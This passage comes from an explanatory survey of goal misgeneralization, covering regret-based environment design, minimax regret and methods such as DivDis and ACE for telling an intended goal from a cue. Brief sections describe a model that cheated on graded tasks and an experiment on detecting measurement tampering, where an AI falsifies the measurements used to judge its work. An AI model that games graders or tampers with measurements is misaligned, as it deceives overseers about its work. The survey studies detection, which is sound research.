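If only the colour-flip rate could differ, the two environments followed the same distribution and the environment labels carried no information, so the lead must have come from something else. The penalty may have acted as a general restraint on the network. It penalizes predictions that are too confident or not confident enough, and a network that memorizes its training examples tends to be too confident on new ones. This restraint would have changed the network's inductive bias in a way that happened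 to favour the digit's shape over its colour.

Another possibility is that the environments did differ in some way. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the relation between learned features and labels varied across environments. The median over features was 0.12 for the digits at γ = 0, against 0.45 at γ = 0.8. Sampling noise alone would produce a value above zero, but a real difference could also have contributed. A third possibility is that the researchers chose the penalty weight by its results on test images, as partly happened in the original Colored MNIST experiment.

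Grunenwald and colleagues' text classifiers showed no such lead when their environments were identical. They trained only the last layer, which leaves less room for a penalty to restrain memorization, so their result fits the first explanation. Training with the same penalty on one pooled environment would test this. If the lead survived, it would not be due to invariance.

### Choosing what to vary

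Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers measure variation before concluding that the method is at fault. The designer trains an ordinary model, computes how much each learned feature's correlation with the label differs between environments, and collects more diverse environments if the median difference is small. This is a useful check on the data as a whole, but it can miss a single cue whose correlation never changes, which is the case that matters most here. The median can still be large if the correlations of 99 other features vary.

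In CoinRun, a designer who already suspects that the end of the level is a cue can count the levels in which the coin is somewhere else. Shah and colleagues consider the main difficulty with this remedy to be anticipating every relevant kind of variety before deployment. They imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Years of appointments with different friends, times and places would not have separated the goal of booking restaurants from the goal of arranging the meetings she wanted. The designer would have had to include a situation in which she preferred to stay at home, and before 2020 few would have thought of it.

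## Can an automated level designer find the levels that separate them?

Varying the training levels by hand works only for cues that someone has thought of. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program chooses the training levels. One common version searches for levels where the agent earns much less than it could. An agent that ignores the coin does badly wherever the coin is off its path to the end, so the search should find the levels that separate the goal from the cue, even if nobody has identified the cue.

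### Choosing levels by regret

A level generator has free parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the coin, and each setting of them gives one level. *PACE* (2026) notes that there can be so many settings that the agent can train on only a small subset. The simplest approach is *domain randomization*, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the *adversary* scores levels and gives the agent those with high scores. The scores change as the agent learns. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which every level has the same score. Below, "designer" still means the person who sets up the training.

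One possible score is how little the agent earns, but the agent earns least in levels that nobody can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this score in the maze with the cheese in the corner. For most training mixes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the adversary's stored levels, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary levels. The agents learned so little that they did badly even in ordinary levels.

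*Regret* avoids this problem because it compares the agent's return with the best return possible in the same level:

G_R(π, θ) = max over π′ of V_R(π′, θ) − V_R(π, θ).

In the maze, the cheese is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, so a mouse that reaches it in 21 steps earns 0.98. The table shows the regret of a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there.

| Where the cheese is | Best possible return | The mouse's return | Regret |
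|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner, 21 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| On the way to the corner, 21 steps away | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Off the mouse's path, 21 steps away | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced regret-based environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). A program usually doesn't know the best possible return, so they trained two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and used the gap between their returns as the regret. The adversary, which designs the levels, gains only from levels that the antagonist handles better than the protagonist, so it has no reason to build impossible ones. As the protagonist masters simple levels, the adversary has to produce harder ones. They proved that the levels have the highest regret at equilibrium, when neither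 side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Their agents coped better with new environments than agents trained with domain randomization. They aimed to improve skill, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later applied the idea to goals.

The one-move game shows why the adversary has to keep adapting. An agent that always moves toward the end has a regret of 1 when the coin is on the opposite side, so the adversary picks only those levels. An agent trained on them alone could learn to move away from the end. It would then have a regret of 1 in ordinary levels, where the coin and the end are on the same side, and the adversary would switch back to those. If the agent gives the coin weight a and the end weight b, same-side levels require a + b = 1 and opposite-side levels require a − b = 1, so only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both.

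### The definition of a distinguishing level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a level θ as *non-distinguishing* if

argmax V_P(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V_R(π, θ),

where argmax stands for the set of policies with the highest return, P for the proxy goal and R for the intended goal. This is the condition from the opening section in symbols. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns more than C less than the best possible return under the intended goal. When C is 0, each level is either non-distinguishing or distinguishing. When C is larger, some levels are neither, because pursuing the proxy goal costs something there but no more than C.

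A level counts as distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal loses reward. Suppose walls cut the mouse off from the corner but not from the cheese. No policy can achieve the proxy goal, so all policies are equally good at it, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that wants the corner might still come across the cheese. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

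They describe the move from training to deployment by the share of levels that are C-distinguishing, which is α in training and a larger β in deployment. The rest are non-distinguishing. They are most worried about the case where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

### Average return and highest regret

Training rarely finds the best policy, so both theorems concern policies whose return is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Returns range from 0 to 1.

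The first theorem applies to ordinary training, which maximizes average return. If α is no greater than ε, some policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than β·C short of the best return for the intended goal. For example, suppose that α is 1%, ε is 0.02, β is 90% and C is 0.5, and that a policy pursues the proxy goal in every level and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. As in the previous section, its average loss in training is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than 0.5 in 90% of the levels, or more than 0.45 on average.

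The theorem does not model inductive bias, so it shows only that training may return such a policy. The condition on α also allows for the worst case, in which the policy loses all return in the distinguishing levels. A policy that lost only half the return there would stay within the tolerance even if such levels were twice as common.

The second theorem changes the objective. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose highest regret, over all the mixes of levels that the adversary could choose, is as low as possible:

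minimize over π: max over Λ of G_R(π, Λ),

where Λ is a mix of levels and G_R(π, Λ) is the average regret in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of this minimum earns a return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the values of α and β.

A policy can see which level it is in, so some policy acts as well as possible in every level and has no regret. The minimum worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every mix of levels, including the deployment levels. If ε is 0.02, a mouse with a regret of 0.98 in even one possible level is not within ε of the minimum.

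The next table compares the two objectives for a mouse that always goes to the corner. The mouse earns nothing if the cheese is elsewhere, and the best return in the mazes is 0.98.

| Share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere | Average return lost in training | Highest regret in any possible level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.098 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| 0.001% | 0.0000098 | 0.98 |
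| 0%, but the adversary can generate such levels | 0 | 0.98 |

The second proof does not use the proxy goal, so its guarantee covers every cue, including those nobody has noticed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. A policy that comes within ε of the best return in every possible mix of levels must be within ε of the minimax regret.

A real adversary may miss the level with the highest regret. If the regret in the levels it chooses is always within δ of the highest, the bound becomes ε + δ. With ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.05, the agent could fall 0.07 short of the best return in deployment, which may be tolerable. But if the adversary never finds a level with the cheese outside the corner, it finds no regret for the corner-seeking mouse, and δ is 0.98, which makes the bound useless.

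### When some regret is unavoidable

The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant. Suppose that in some levels the coin is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. Its regret will be at least 0.5 in one of the two arrangements, so the lowest maximum regret it can achieve is 0.5. An agent that achieves this by choosing a door at random may also go to the wrong side half the time in levels where the coin is visible, because a regret of 0.5 there does not raise its maximum.

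Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe how this makes learning stagnate. Once the agent has reached the bound in all levels, the adversary picks only levels whose regret cannot be reduced further. The paper proposes refining the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose own mazes were fully visible to the agent, expect a similar refinement to solve the problem for goal misgeneralization too.

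Regret also measures only how far the agent falls short of the best return, not whether it does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that results expressed relative to optimal performance cannot distinguish beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones. They propose comparing the agent's performance with the value obtained if no agent is deployed. Suppose this baseline is 0. In one level, the best return is 1 and the agent earns 0.4, while in another the best return is 0.1 and the agent earns −0.5. The regret is 0.6 in both, so the adversary treats them alike, although the agent does some good in the first and makes things worse in the second. This matters little if training pushes regret close to zero everywhere, but a great deal if training stops early or some regret is unavoidable.

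### Three mazes and two adversaries

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in the three games from the previous section, all in mazes of 13 × 13 squares. In the game with the dish, touching either the cheese or the dish ended the level. In keys and chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while most of the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They tried shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0% and 100% for comparison.

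They compared domain randomization with two kinds of adversary. *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it draws new levels from the generator and estimates the agent's regret in them without training the agent on them. In the others, the agent trains on stored levels. PLR updates its estimates and keeps the levels with the highest regret. ACCEL does the same, but also randomly changes levels the agent has just trained on and considers the altered copies for the store. In the main experiments, these changes moved walls, the mouse's starting point or single keys and chests, but never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

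Each adversary used one of two regret measures. The *estimated* regret is the highest return the agent has earned in a level minus its current average there. The *exact* regret uses the best possible return instead of the highest so far, and a separate program calculates it. In the cheese mazes, the program finds the shortest path. In the maze with keys and chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect them.

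Domain randomization failed below the shares reported in the previous section. In the corner maze, it needed a share of about 10%, but all the regret-based methods still produced mice that went for the cheese at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, while PLR with estimated regret was the weakest regret-based method overall.

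According to the published settings, the agent trained in the cheese mazes for 200 million steps, with 128 steps per level, or about 1.6 million levels. If 0.001% of levels are distinguishing, domain randomization would show the agent about 16 of them. ACCEL draws about as many new levels in a run, but once it has stored a distinguishing level, it can produce altered copies that are also distinguishing, while PLR can only replay the ones it has drawn.

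Replay helps by increasing the share of distinguishing levels. In the one-move game with an end signal three times as strong as the coin's, if the adversary raises the share of levels with the coin opposite the end from 1% to 50%, gradient descent shifts the agent's weight to the coin about 28 times as fast. In the experiments, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them, except when they used estimated regret in the maze with keys and chests.

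In the maze with the dish, domain randomization gradually stopped failing at a share of 0.1% when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, it achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million. Using an adversary added a modest amount of computation, with a run in the cheese mazes taking about 80 minutes instead of 40.

The maze with the dish also tested the inductive bias. The agent received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, all the methods were fairly robust, even at small shares. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to fail, but the adversaries still found distinguishing levels at about the same rate, and their agents did about as well as before. The adversary's search therefore does not seem to depend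 on which feature is easier for the agent to learn.

The theory predicts success at any share, but in practice most combinations of adversary and regret measure failed below some share. The adversaries could replay only levels they had drawn or copied, so they approached the highest regret only when the right levels turned up. Even the better agents handled some cheese positions poorly.

### How an estimate of regret can fail

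In the maze with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse might spend its time gathering keys and open only one chest. If it has never done better in that level, its highest return and its current average are both about 1, so the estimated regret is about 0. The exact regret is close to 2, because a good mouse could have opened all three chests. The adversary therefore drops the level from its store. An ordinary level in which the mouse sometimes opens two chests and sometimes three has a higher estimated regret, although the mouse's behavior there reveals little about its goal.

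In the cheese mazes, one lucky encounter corrects the estimate, because the mouse's highest return in that level is then nearly 1. In the chest levels, a correction takes several lucky steps in a row, because the agent must open three scarce chests quickly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that ACCEL's flexibility hurt it here, because the inaccurate estimates misdirected it more than they did PLR.

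The problem is general. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that methods have to estimate regret because the best policy for each level is usually unknown. One common estimate compares the agent's return with the return its own critic predicted, which introduces a bias because the prediction depends on the current policy. Using the highest return so far reduces this bias. Either way, a poor estimate can steer the adversary towards levels where the agent does badly by chance, or away from levels that would teach it something. Researchers were still working on better estimates in 2026, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

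Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate network to estimate the best return, much as the antagonist did in 2020. This could help, but an antagonist trained on the same levels may have learned the same wrong goal. If both agents run past the coin, their returns are equal and the estimated regret is zero.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* replaces regret with *learnability*, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This is a reasonable way to build skill, but it could skip the levels that separate the intended goal from the cue. If an agent always misses a coin in some position, it never solves that level, so the level would score low. Levels in which the agent hits the coin by accident about half the time would score high and might still teach it to value the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that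 nobody had studied learnability for goal misgeneralization.

### Who has to know what

Regret-based design does not require the designer to name the cue, but it does require other knowledge. The next table shows where that knowledge came from in the 2025 experiments.

| What someone has to know | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| That the cheese can be somewhere other than the corner | The researchers, who wrote a generator or edits that could move it |
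| Which behaviour deserves reward in those levels | The researchers, through the game's reward |
| The best possible return in a level | A program written for the game, or the agent's own record |
| Which cue the agent might follow | The researchers, but only to set up the experiment, since training did not use it |

The theorem's guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can produce. If CoinRun's generator always puts the coin beside the wall and nothing else can move it, an agent that runs to the end has no regret in any available level. The two-designer proof then applies to the adversary too. Regret-based design succeeds by producing levels in which the two designers would give different rewards.

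Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this with other versions of ACCEL. In one, the edits placed the cheese outside the corner only as often as the training mix did, so they never did when that share was 0%. Another version ended each series of 12 edits by moving the cheese to a random place. It filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the training mix had none, with both exact and estimated regret, and it prevented goal misgeneralization. The edits helped the agent because the researchers had written an operation that moved the cheese.

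How serious this limitation is depends on how the designer builds the generator. In a maze, varying the position of every object is easy, and a designer could do it routinely without suspecting any cue. Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant is a much harder case, because the simulator would need to include a pandemic, or at least people who sometimes prefer not to go out. If every available level is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that other assumptions may be necessary, such as an expert whom the agent can ask for help. CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores this idea.

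Some newer methods may widen the range of levels. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that act in them, as opponents in a zero-sum game. A language model might write a level that moves an object the designer had left in place. But the paper's tests on unseen environments mainly measured skill, using mazes with larger layouts and longer sequences of steps, and a simulated town with sharper turns and narrower lanes than the one used in training. As of autumn 2026, there seems to be no published test of whether such methods separate an intended goal from a perfectly correlated cue, and no published repeat of the 2025 experiments in a larger game.

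### The reward has to be right in unusual levels

The guarantee also assumes that the reward favours the intended goal in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be wrong in such corner cases, which designers are less likely to have considered. The researchers suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels and still encourage safe behaviour there.

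An adversary can make a mistake in the reward more damaging. Suppose that the best return in a normal level is 1, but in one level out of 10,000 a bug gives 10 for running into a particular wall. Under domain randomization, exploiting the bug would raise an agent's average return by only 0.0009, so the agent might never learn to do it. But an agent that gets 1 in that level has a regret of 9 there, far more than in any normal level. An adversary with exact regret would therefore pick that level first and train the agent to hit the wall. An adversary with estimated regret would do the same once the agent had hit the wall by accident.

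Faulty rewards are also a concern in training language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. This model often cheated on graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. A search for high regret could favour similar environments without anyone intending it, because regret includes the reward available from a loophole that the model has not yet exploited.

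The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes systems that create their own training tasks and environments. One of them, which trains models to use tools, pairs each generated task with a program that checks the result. No person has to assign the reward for each task, but the check still has to reflect what the designer wants. If it tests only for a cue, such as the presence of an output file, the task gives no evidence against pursuing the cue.

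Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect minimax regret to become more useful as AI systems improve, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret. They are plausibly right about the search, but a better search also finds more levels in which the reward is wrong, and someone still has to say what the agent should have done in those levels.

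## Can unlabelled data and a few human answers pick out the intended goal?

A person has to say what an agent should do when the goal and the cue call for different actions, but a single answer may be enough if a program has already narrowed the possibilities to two. Several methods therefore work in two steps. First, a program learns two or more solutions that agree on the training data but differ on *unlabelled data*, which are examples from a new setting without rewards or correct answers. A person then gives the right answer for a few examples where the solutions disagree, and the program keeps the solution that matches those answers.

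### Learning two solutions at once

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed a method of this type, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their example, like that of Arjovsky and colleagues, is cows on grass and camels on sand, but here every training picture fits that pattern. Suppose the unlabelled pictures include a cow in the desert. A classifier that relies on the animal will label it "cow", and one that relies on the background will label it "camel". The correct label for that picture shows which classifier to keep.

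DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, which are separate output layers on top of shared features. Training minimizes

Σᵢ (error of head i on the labelled data) + λ₁ · Σᵢⱼ (mutual information between heads i and j on the unlabelled data) + λ₂ · Σᵢ (distance between head i's mix of answers and an expected mix).

The error term keeps every head accurate on the training data. *Mutual information* measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's and is zero when the answers are statistically independent. The last term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled example.

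Lee and colleagues minimize the mutual information between the heads' answers instead of simply rewarding the heads for giving different answers. A head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would rely on the same feature, and its answers would completely reveal the other's. Minimizing mutual information rules out both copies and opposites, so it pushes the heads towards different features.

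### Benchmarks without exceptions

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues altered standard datasets so that the cue always matched the label. One dataset has pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The researchers removed the 240 pictures, out of 4,795 in the original training set, that showed a bird on a mismatched background. They did the same with photographs of celebrities, using four pairs of features, such as a slightly open mouth and lipstick. In a third dataset, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related, they made words such as "never" a perfect cue for contradiction.

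The unlabelled data still contained the exceptions. DivDis used two heads and chose between them with 16 labels. The table compares it with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which gives more weight to the combination of label and cue with the highest error. Each entry is the method's accuracy on its worst combination.

| Task and cue | Guessing | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
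| Type of bird; background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth; lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Wavy hair; high cheekbones | 50.0% | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Relation of sentences; negation | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

With ordinary training, the network classified the bird pictures almost entirely by background. Group DRO could not correct this because the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation for it to weight more heavily. DivDis had the highest score on three of the four face tasks. On the fourth, wavy hair, ordinary training did fairly well, so the network's inductive bias probably favoured the hair anyway.

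This comparison favours DivDis, since the other methods had neither the unlabelled data nor the 16 labels. Lee and colleagues therefore gave two baselines between 4 and 128 labelled examples from the new setting. One added the examples to the ordinary training set, and the other trained a network as usual and then refitted its last layer on those examples. On the birds and faces, DivDis with 4 labels outperformed both baselines with 128.

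The labels help little without the first step. When Lee and colleagues trained two separate networks in the ordinary way and used labels to pick the better one, the worst-case accuracy on the birds was only 36.0%. Both networks had presumably learned to follow the background, so neither would have been much better than the other.

DivDis helped less with a cue that occurs naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. Among patients without a drain, a classifier trained with DivDis had a 0.737 chance of scoring an ill patient above a healthy one, compared with 0.717 after ordinary training.

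### How many answers are needed

When only two answers are possible and two heads disagree on an example, exactly one of them is right. If one head is right everywhere, a single correct answer to such an example identifies it. The training data cannot identify it, because two designers with different goals could have the same training data but would answer this example differently. Choosing among m equally likely hypotheses takes at least log₂ m yes-or-no answers, which is 2 for four hypotheses and 10 for a thousand.

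Real heads make mistakes, so one human answer can favor the worse head. If the better head is right on 80% of the conflicting examples, checking one at random will identify it 80% of the time, and taking the majority over five will identify it 94% of the time.

The designer also has to find the conflicting examples. A designer who labels examples at random and wants a 95% chance of including at least one conflict needs 5 labels if half the examples are conflicts, 29 if a tenth are, and 299 if one in a hundred is. Lee and colleagues instead ask for labels where the heads' predictions differ most. In a test with pictures that combined a digit and a vehicle, one label chosen this way was enough to identify the right head, while random labelling needed about 32.

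Lee and colleagues also prove a general bound for random labels when no head is perfect. With N heads and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best and second-best heads, the number of labels that suffices to find the best head with probability 1 − δ is

2 · (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

For two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, this comes to 36 labels. Twenty heads would need only 54, because the number of labels grows logarithmically with the number of heads. Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

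A single trained model is a poor guide to which questions to ask. Researchers often label the examples on which the model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that this fails when the model has learned a cue, because the model is then confident and wrong on the examples that would correct it. In the one-move game, an agent with a weight of 0.1 on the coin and 0.9 on the end gives the wrong side a score of 0.8 out of 1 when the coin is not at the end. A search for uncertainty would miss these levels, but a second head that follows the coin would flag them.

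### Two rewards for CoinRun

In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with a method they call the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). They knew of no earlier use of such methods in reinforcement learning. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right and receiving no rewards, while the program saved the images from the first 50 time steps.

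ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly. After the coin reward was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using this learned reward instead of the game's own.

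Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent, which received no human answer and pursued the average of the two rewards. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Human answers | Coin collected | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that moves right at random | 0 | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 0 | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 0 | 65.42% | 9.92 |
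| ACE, chosen reward | 1 | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Agents can collect coins by accident, so the margins over the baseline are more informative than the coin rates. With 50,000 levels, chance differences between levels amount to only about 0.2 points. But the figures include only one result per method, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The agent with the chosen reward still missed the coin in 28.3% of the levels. Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill and others a remaining tendency to run right. Armstrong and colleagues do not compare this agent with one trained on real rewards for moved coins, which would help separate the two causes. They did see their agent turn back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. The results therefore support the claim that the agent's goal changed, but Armstrong and colleagues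 base their claim to have shown that the problem is "solveable" on only one game.

The prudent agent's success without a human answer does not contradict the two-designer proof, which concerns levels where an agent can achieve only one of the goals. In the CoinRun tests, reaching the wall did not end the level, so an agent could reach it and then return for the coin. If a level ended as soon as the agent reached either, the average reward would be half for each, and the prudent agent would have no reason to prefer the coin.

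Armstrong and colleagues write that their method uses no new reward information in the new levels. This is true of the prudent agent, but the other agent learned which situation deserved the reward from a person who chose between two pictures. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) gave the 72% figure without mentioning the human answer, and described ACE as testing which objective best accounts for the new data. Without rewards, the new levels could show that the two objectives differ but not which one was intended. The result is hard to check because the method was proprietary and the 2023 paper does not explain how the method formed its two candidate objectives.

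### What the unlabelled data have to contain

If the coin is also at the end of every unlabelled level, the two heads can agree on all of them, and a person's answers cannot favor one head over the other. Exploring 50 levels was enough in CoinRun because the researchers had moved the coins. If only one level in 1,000 had a moved coin, the chance of finding one in 50 levels would be about 5%, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 levels.

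The designer has to collect examples from a setting where the cue stops matching the intended goal, but does not have to know the cue in advance. Examples from before 2020 would not have helped Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant, but examples from the first weeks of the pandemic could have, if the assistant had asked its user before booking a restaurant.

Having some conflicts is not always enough. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares DivDis with D-BAT, a related method introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains several models to fit the same training data while making them disagree as much as possible on data from elsewhere. DivDis works best when the heads' answers are independent, while D-BAT works best when they always differ.

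In the one-move game, suppose one head goes to the coin's side and the other to the end's side, which is the pair a designer would want. The *conflict rate* is the share of unlabelled levels where the coin and the end are on opposite sides. Each method is designed to reduce a particular quantity to zero, and the table shows the value of that quantity for this pair.

| Conflict rate | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: share of levels with the same answer |
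|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0% |

DivDis therefore favours the correct pair when the conflict rate is 50%, and D-BAT favours it when the rate is 100%. At 10%, both methods penalize the correct pair, and a network can reduce the penalty by giving different answers to examples on which the goal and the cue agree.

Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple task with two features, where the first model has learned the cue. D-BAT's second model recovers the true rule at a conflict rate of 100% but overshoots it at 50%. A version of DivDis recovers the rule at 50% but learns a compromise between the rule and the cue at 100%. On images that paired a digit with a vehicle, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the conflict rate moved away from each method's best value, and it fell to chance when there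 were no conflicts. Changing the number of hypotheses or the weight of the disagreement term did not recover the lost accuracy.

### Which solutions make the shortlist

A label can only help choose among the solutions that the first step has found. A flexible network can fit the training data and still label the unlabelled examples in almost any way. Suppose four unlabelled pictures all show cows. There are six ways to call exactly two of them "cow" and one way to call none of them "cow". Any two of these seven labellings agree on at most two pictures, so the set is very diverse, yet no labelling is right on more than half the pictures. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version, in which nearly twice as many diverse hypotheses as there are examples can all do no better than chance.

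The methods succeed in practice because a network's inductive bias favours rules based on recognizable features over arbitrary labellings, so the choice of network matters a great deal. Benoit and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best networks on the bird pictures and on a set of photographs and drawings of household items, and no network was best on both. With the second-best networks for the birds, D-BAT stayed at 57.1% and DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7% when the number of hypotheses rose from two to five.

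Benoit and colleagues always reported the best hypothesis, so these figures already reflect a perfect choice, and more human answers would not have raised them.

They also showed that the best network depends on the unlabelled data. They trained D-BAT on photographs in which the true label coincided with two other rules. One was easier for a plain fully connected network to learn, and the other was easier for a convolutional network. In the unlabelled photographs, the true label was always the opposite of one rule and unrelated to the other.

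| Rule that the true label always contradicted in the unlabelled data | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| The one that the fully connected network favoured | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one that the convolutional network favoured | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Both rows used the same training data, and guessing would score 50%. A network did well when the unlabelled data contradicted the rule it would otherwise have learned, because D-BAT then pushed its second model towards the true label.

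The intended feature may also be too hard for any head to find. Lee and colleagues tested four heads on collages of four images, where each image predicted the label perfectly in training. The best head for each type of image reached 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and only 53.4% on colour photographs, where an upper-bound comparison reached 68.7%. If the photograph were the intended feature, a person's correct answer would select a head that hardly used it.

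### Selective disagreement and generated pictures

A public version of ACE addresses the conflict-rate problem. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes training two heads on images or text, with a minimum conflict rate set by the designer. At each step, the program picks the unlabelled examples on which the heads already differ most and trains the heads to differ more confidently on them. With 64 unlabelled examples in a step and a minimum of 10%, it would pick three examples for each of the two ways in which the heads can differ. It leaves the other examples alone, so training does not push the heads to invent conflicts there.

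Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of heads incurs no penalty under this rule as long as the minimum does not exceed the true rate. On six datasets with complete correlations, ACE with a 10% minimum outperformed the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With a 50% minimum, it outperformed them at true rates of 50% and above but did poorly below 50%. The researchers again used test labels to match the heads to the correct features, so these results concern only the first step.

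They suggest trying several minimums and keeping the highest one that does not sharply raise the error on held-out data. They acknowledge that their threshold is ad hoc and that they set it knowing the true rates. They also warn that the heads may learn to differ because of unrelated features while both stay accurate in training.

Another successor, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca et al., 2025), generates the conflicting examples with diffusion models, a type of image generator. At certain stages of training, these models produced pictures with new combinations of features, even though the features were correlated in the training pictures. Scimeca et al. trained sets of classifiers to disagree on the generated pictures and reported results on par with methods that collect extra data. A designer might then not need to find pictures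 of cows in the desert. But two designers with different goals would get the same pictures, so someone would still have to say which feature is the shortcut.

### Choosing without asking anyone

Some methods replace the human answer with an assumption. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained one model that sees mainly shapes and another that sees mainly textures. Each model labelled the unlabelled examples it was most confident about, and both learned from the combined labels. When the unlabelled data lacked the misleading correlation, this steered the models away from relying on it. The designer's contribution is to choose the two biases. If both designers in the two-designer argument used the same pair of models, they would get the same result, so the method could not find the intended goal for both.

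Daniels and colleagues used a different assumption in an experiment on *measurement tampering*, where an AI system falsifies the measurements used to judge its work. In the trusted training cases, the measurements look good exactly when the outcome is good, so a classifier can learn to recognize either good measurements or good outcomes. In the untrusted cases, about 10% of the apparent successes were fake. In one dataset, a diamond may have left its vault although the measurements indicate that it is still there.

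The researchers knew that the tampering in these datasets happened only when the outcome was bad. The two heads could therefore disagree only when the measurements looked good and the outcome was bad, so the head that answered "bad" had to be the one that tracked the outcome, and no human answer was needed to identify it. On the diamond data, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method at separating real from fake successes, without using the untrusted measurements. The existing method was still better on both datasets. If a system could also make good outcomes look bad, the two heads could disagree in both directions, and the researchers would need a correct answer for at least one disputed case.

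## Can language, expert help or inspection of the agent supply the missing information?

Designers can also indicate the intended goal without labelling disputed examples. They can describe the task to the agent in words, let it ask an expert, or read the finished policy themselves and reject it if it follows the wrong feature. With language models, they can supply an unwanted trait separately during training so that the model doesn't absorb it.

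### Naming the goal in words

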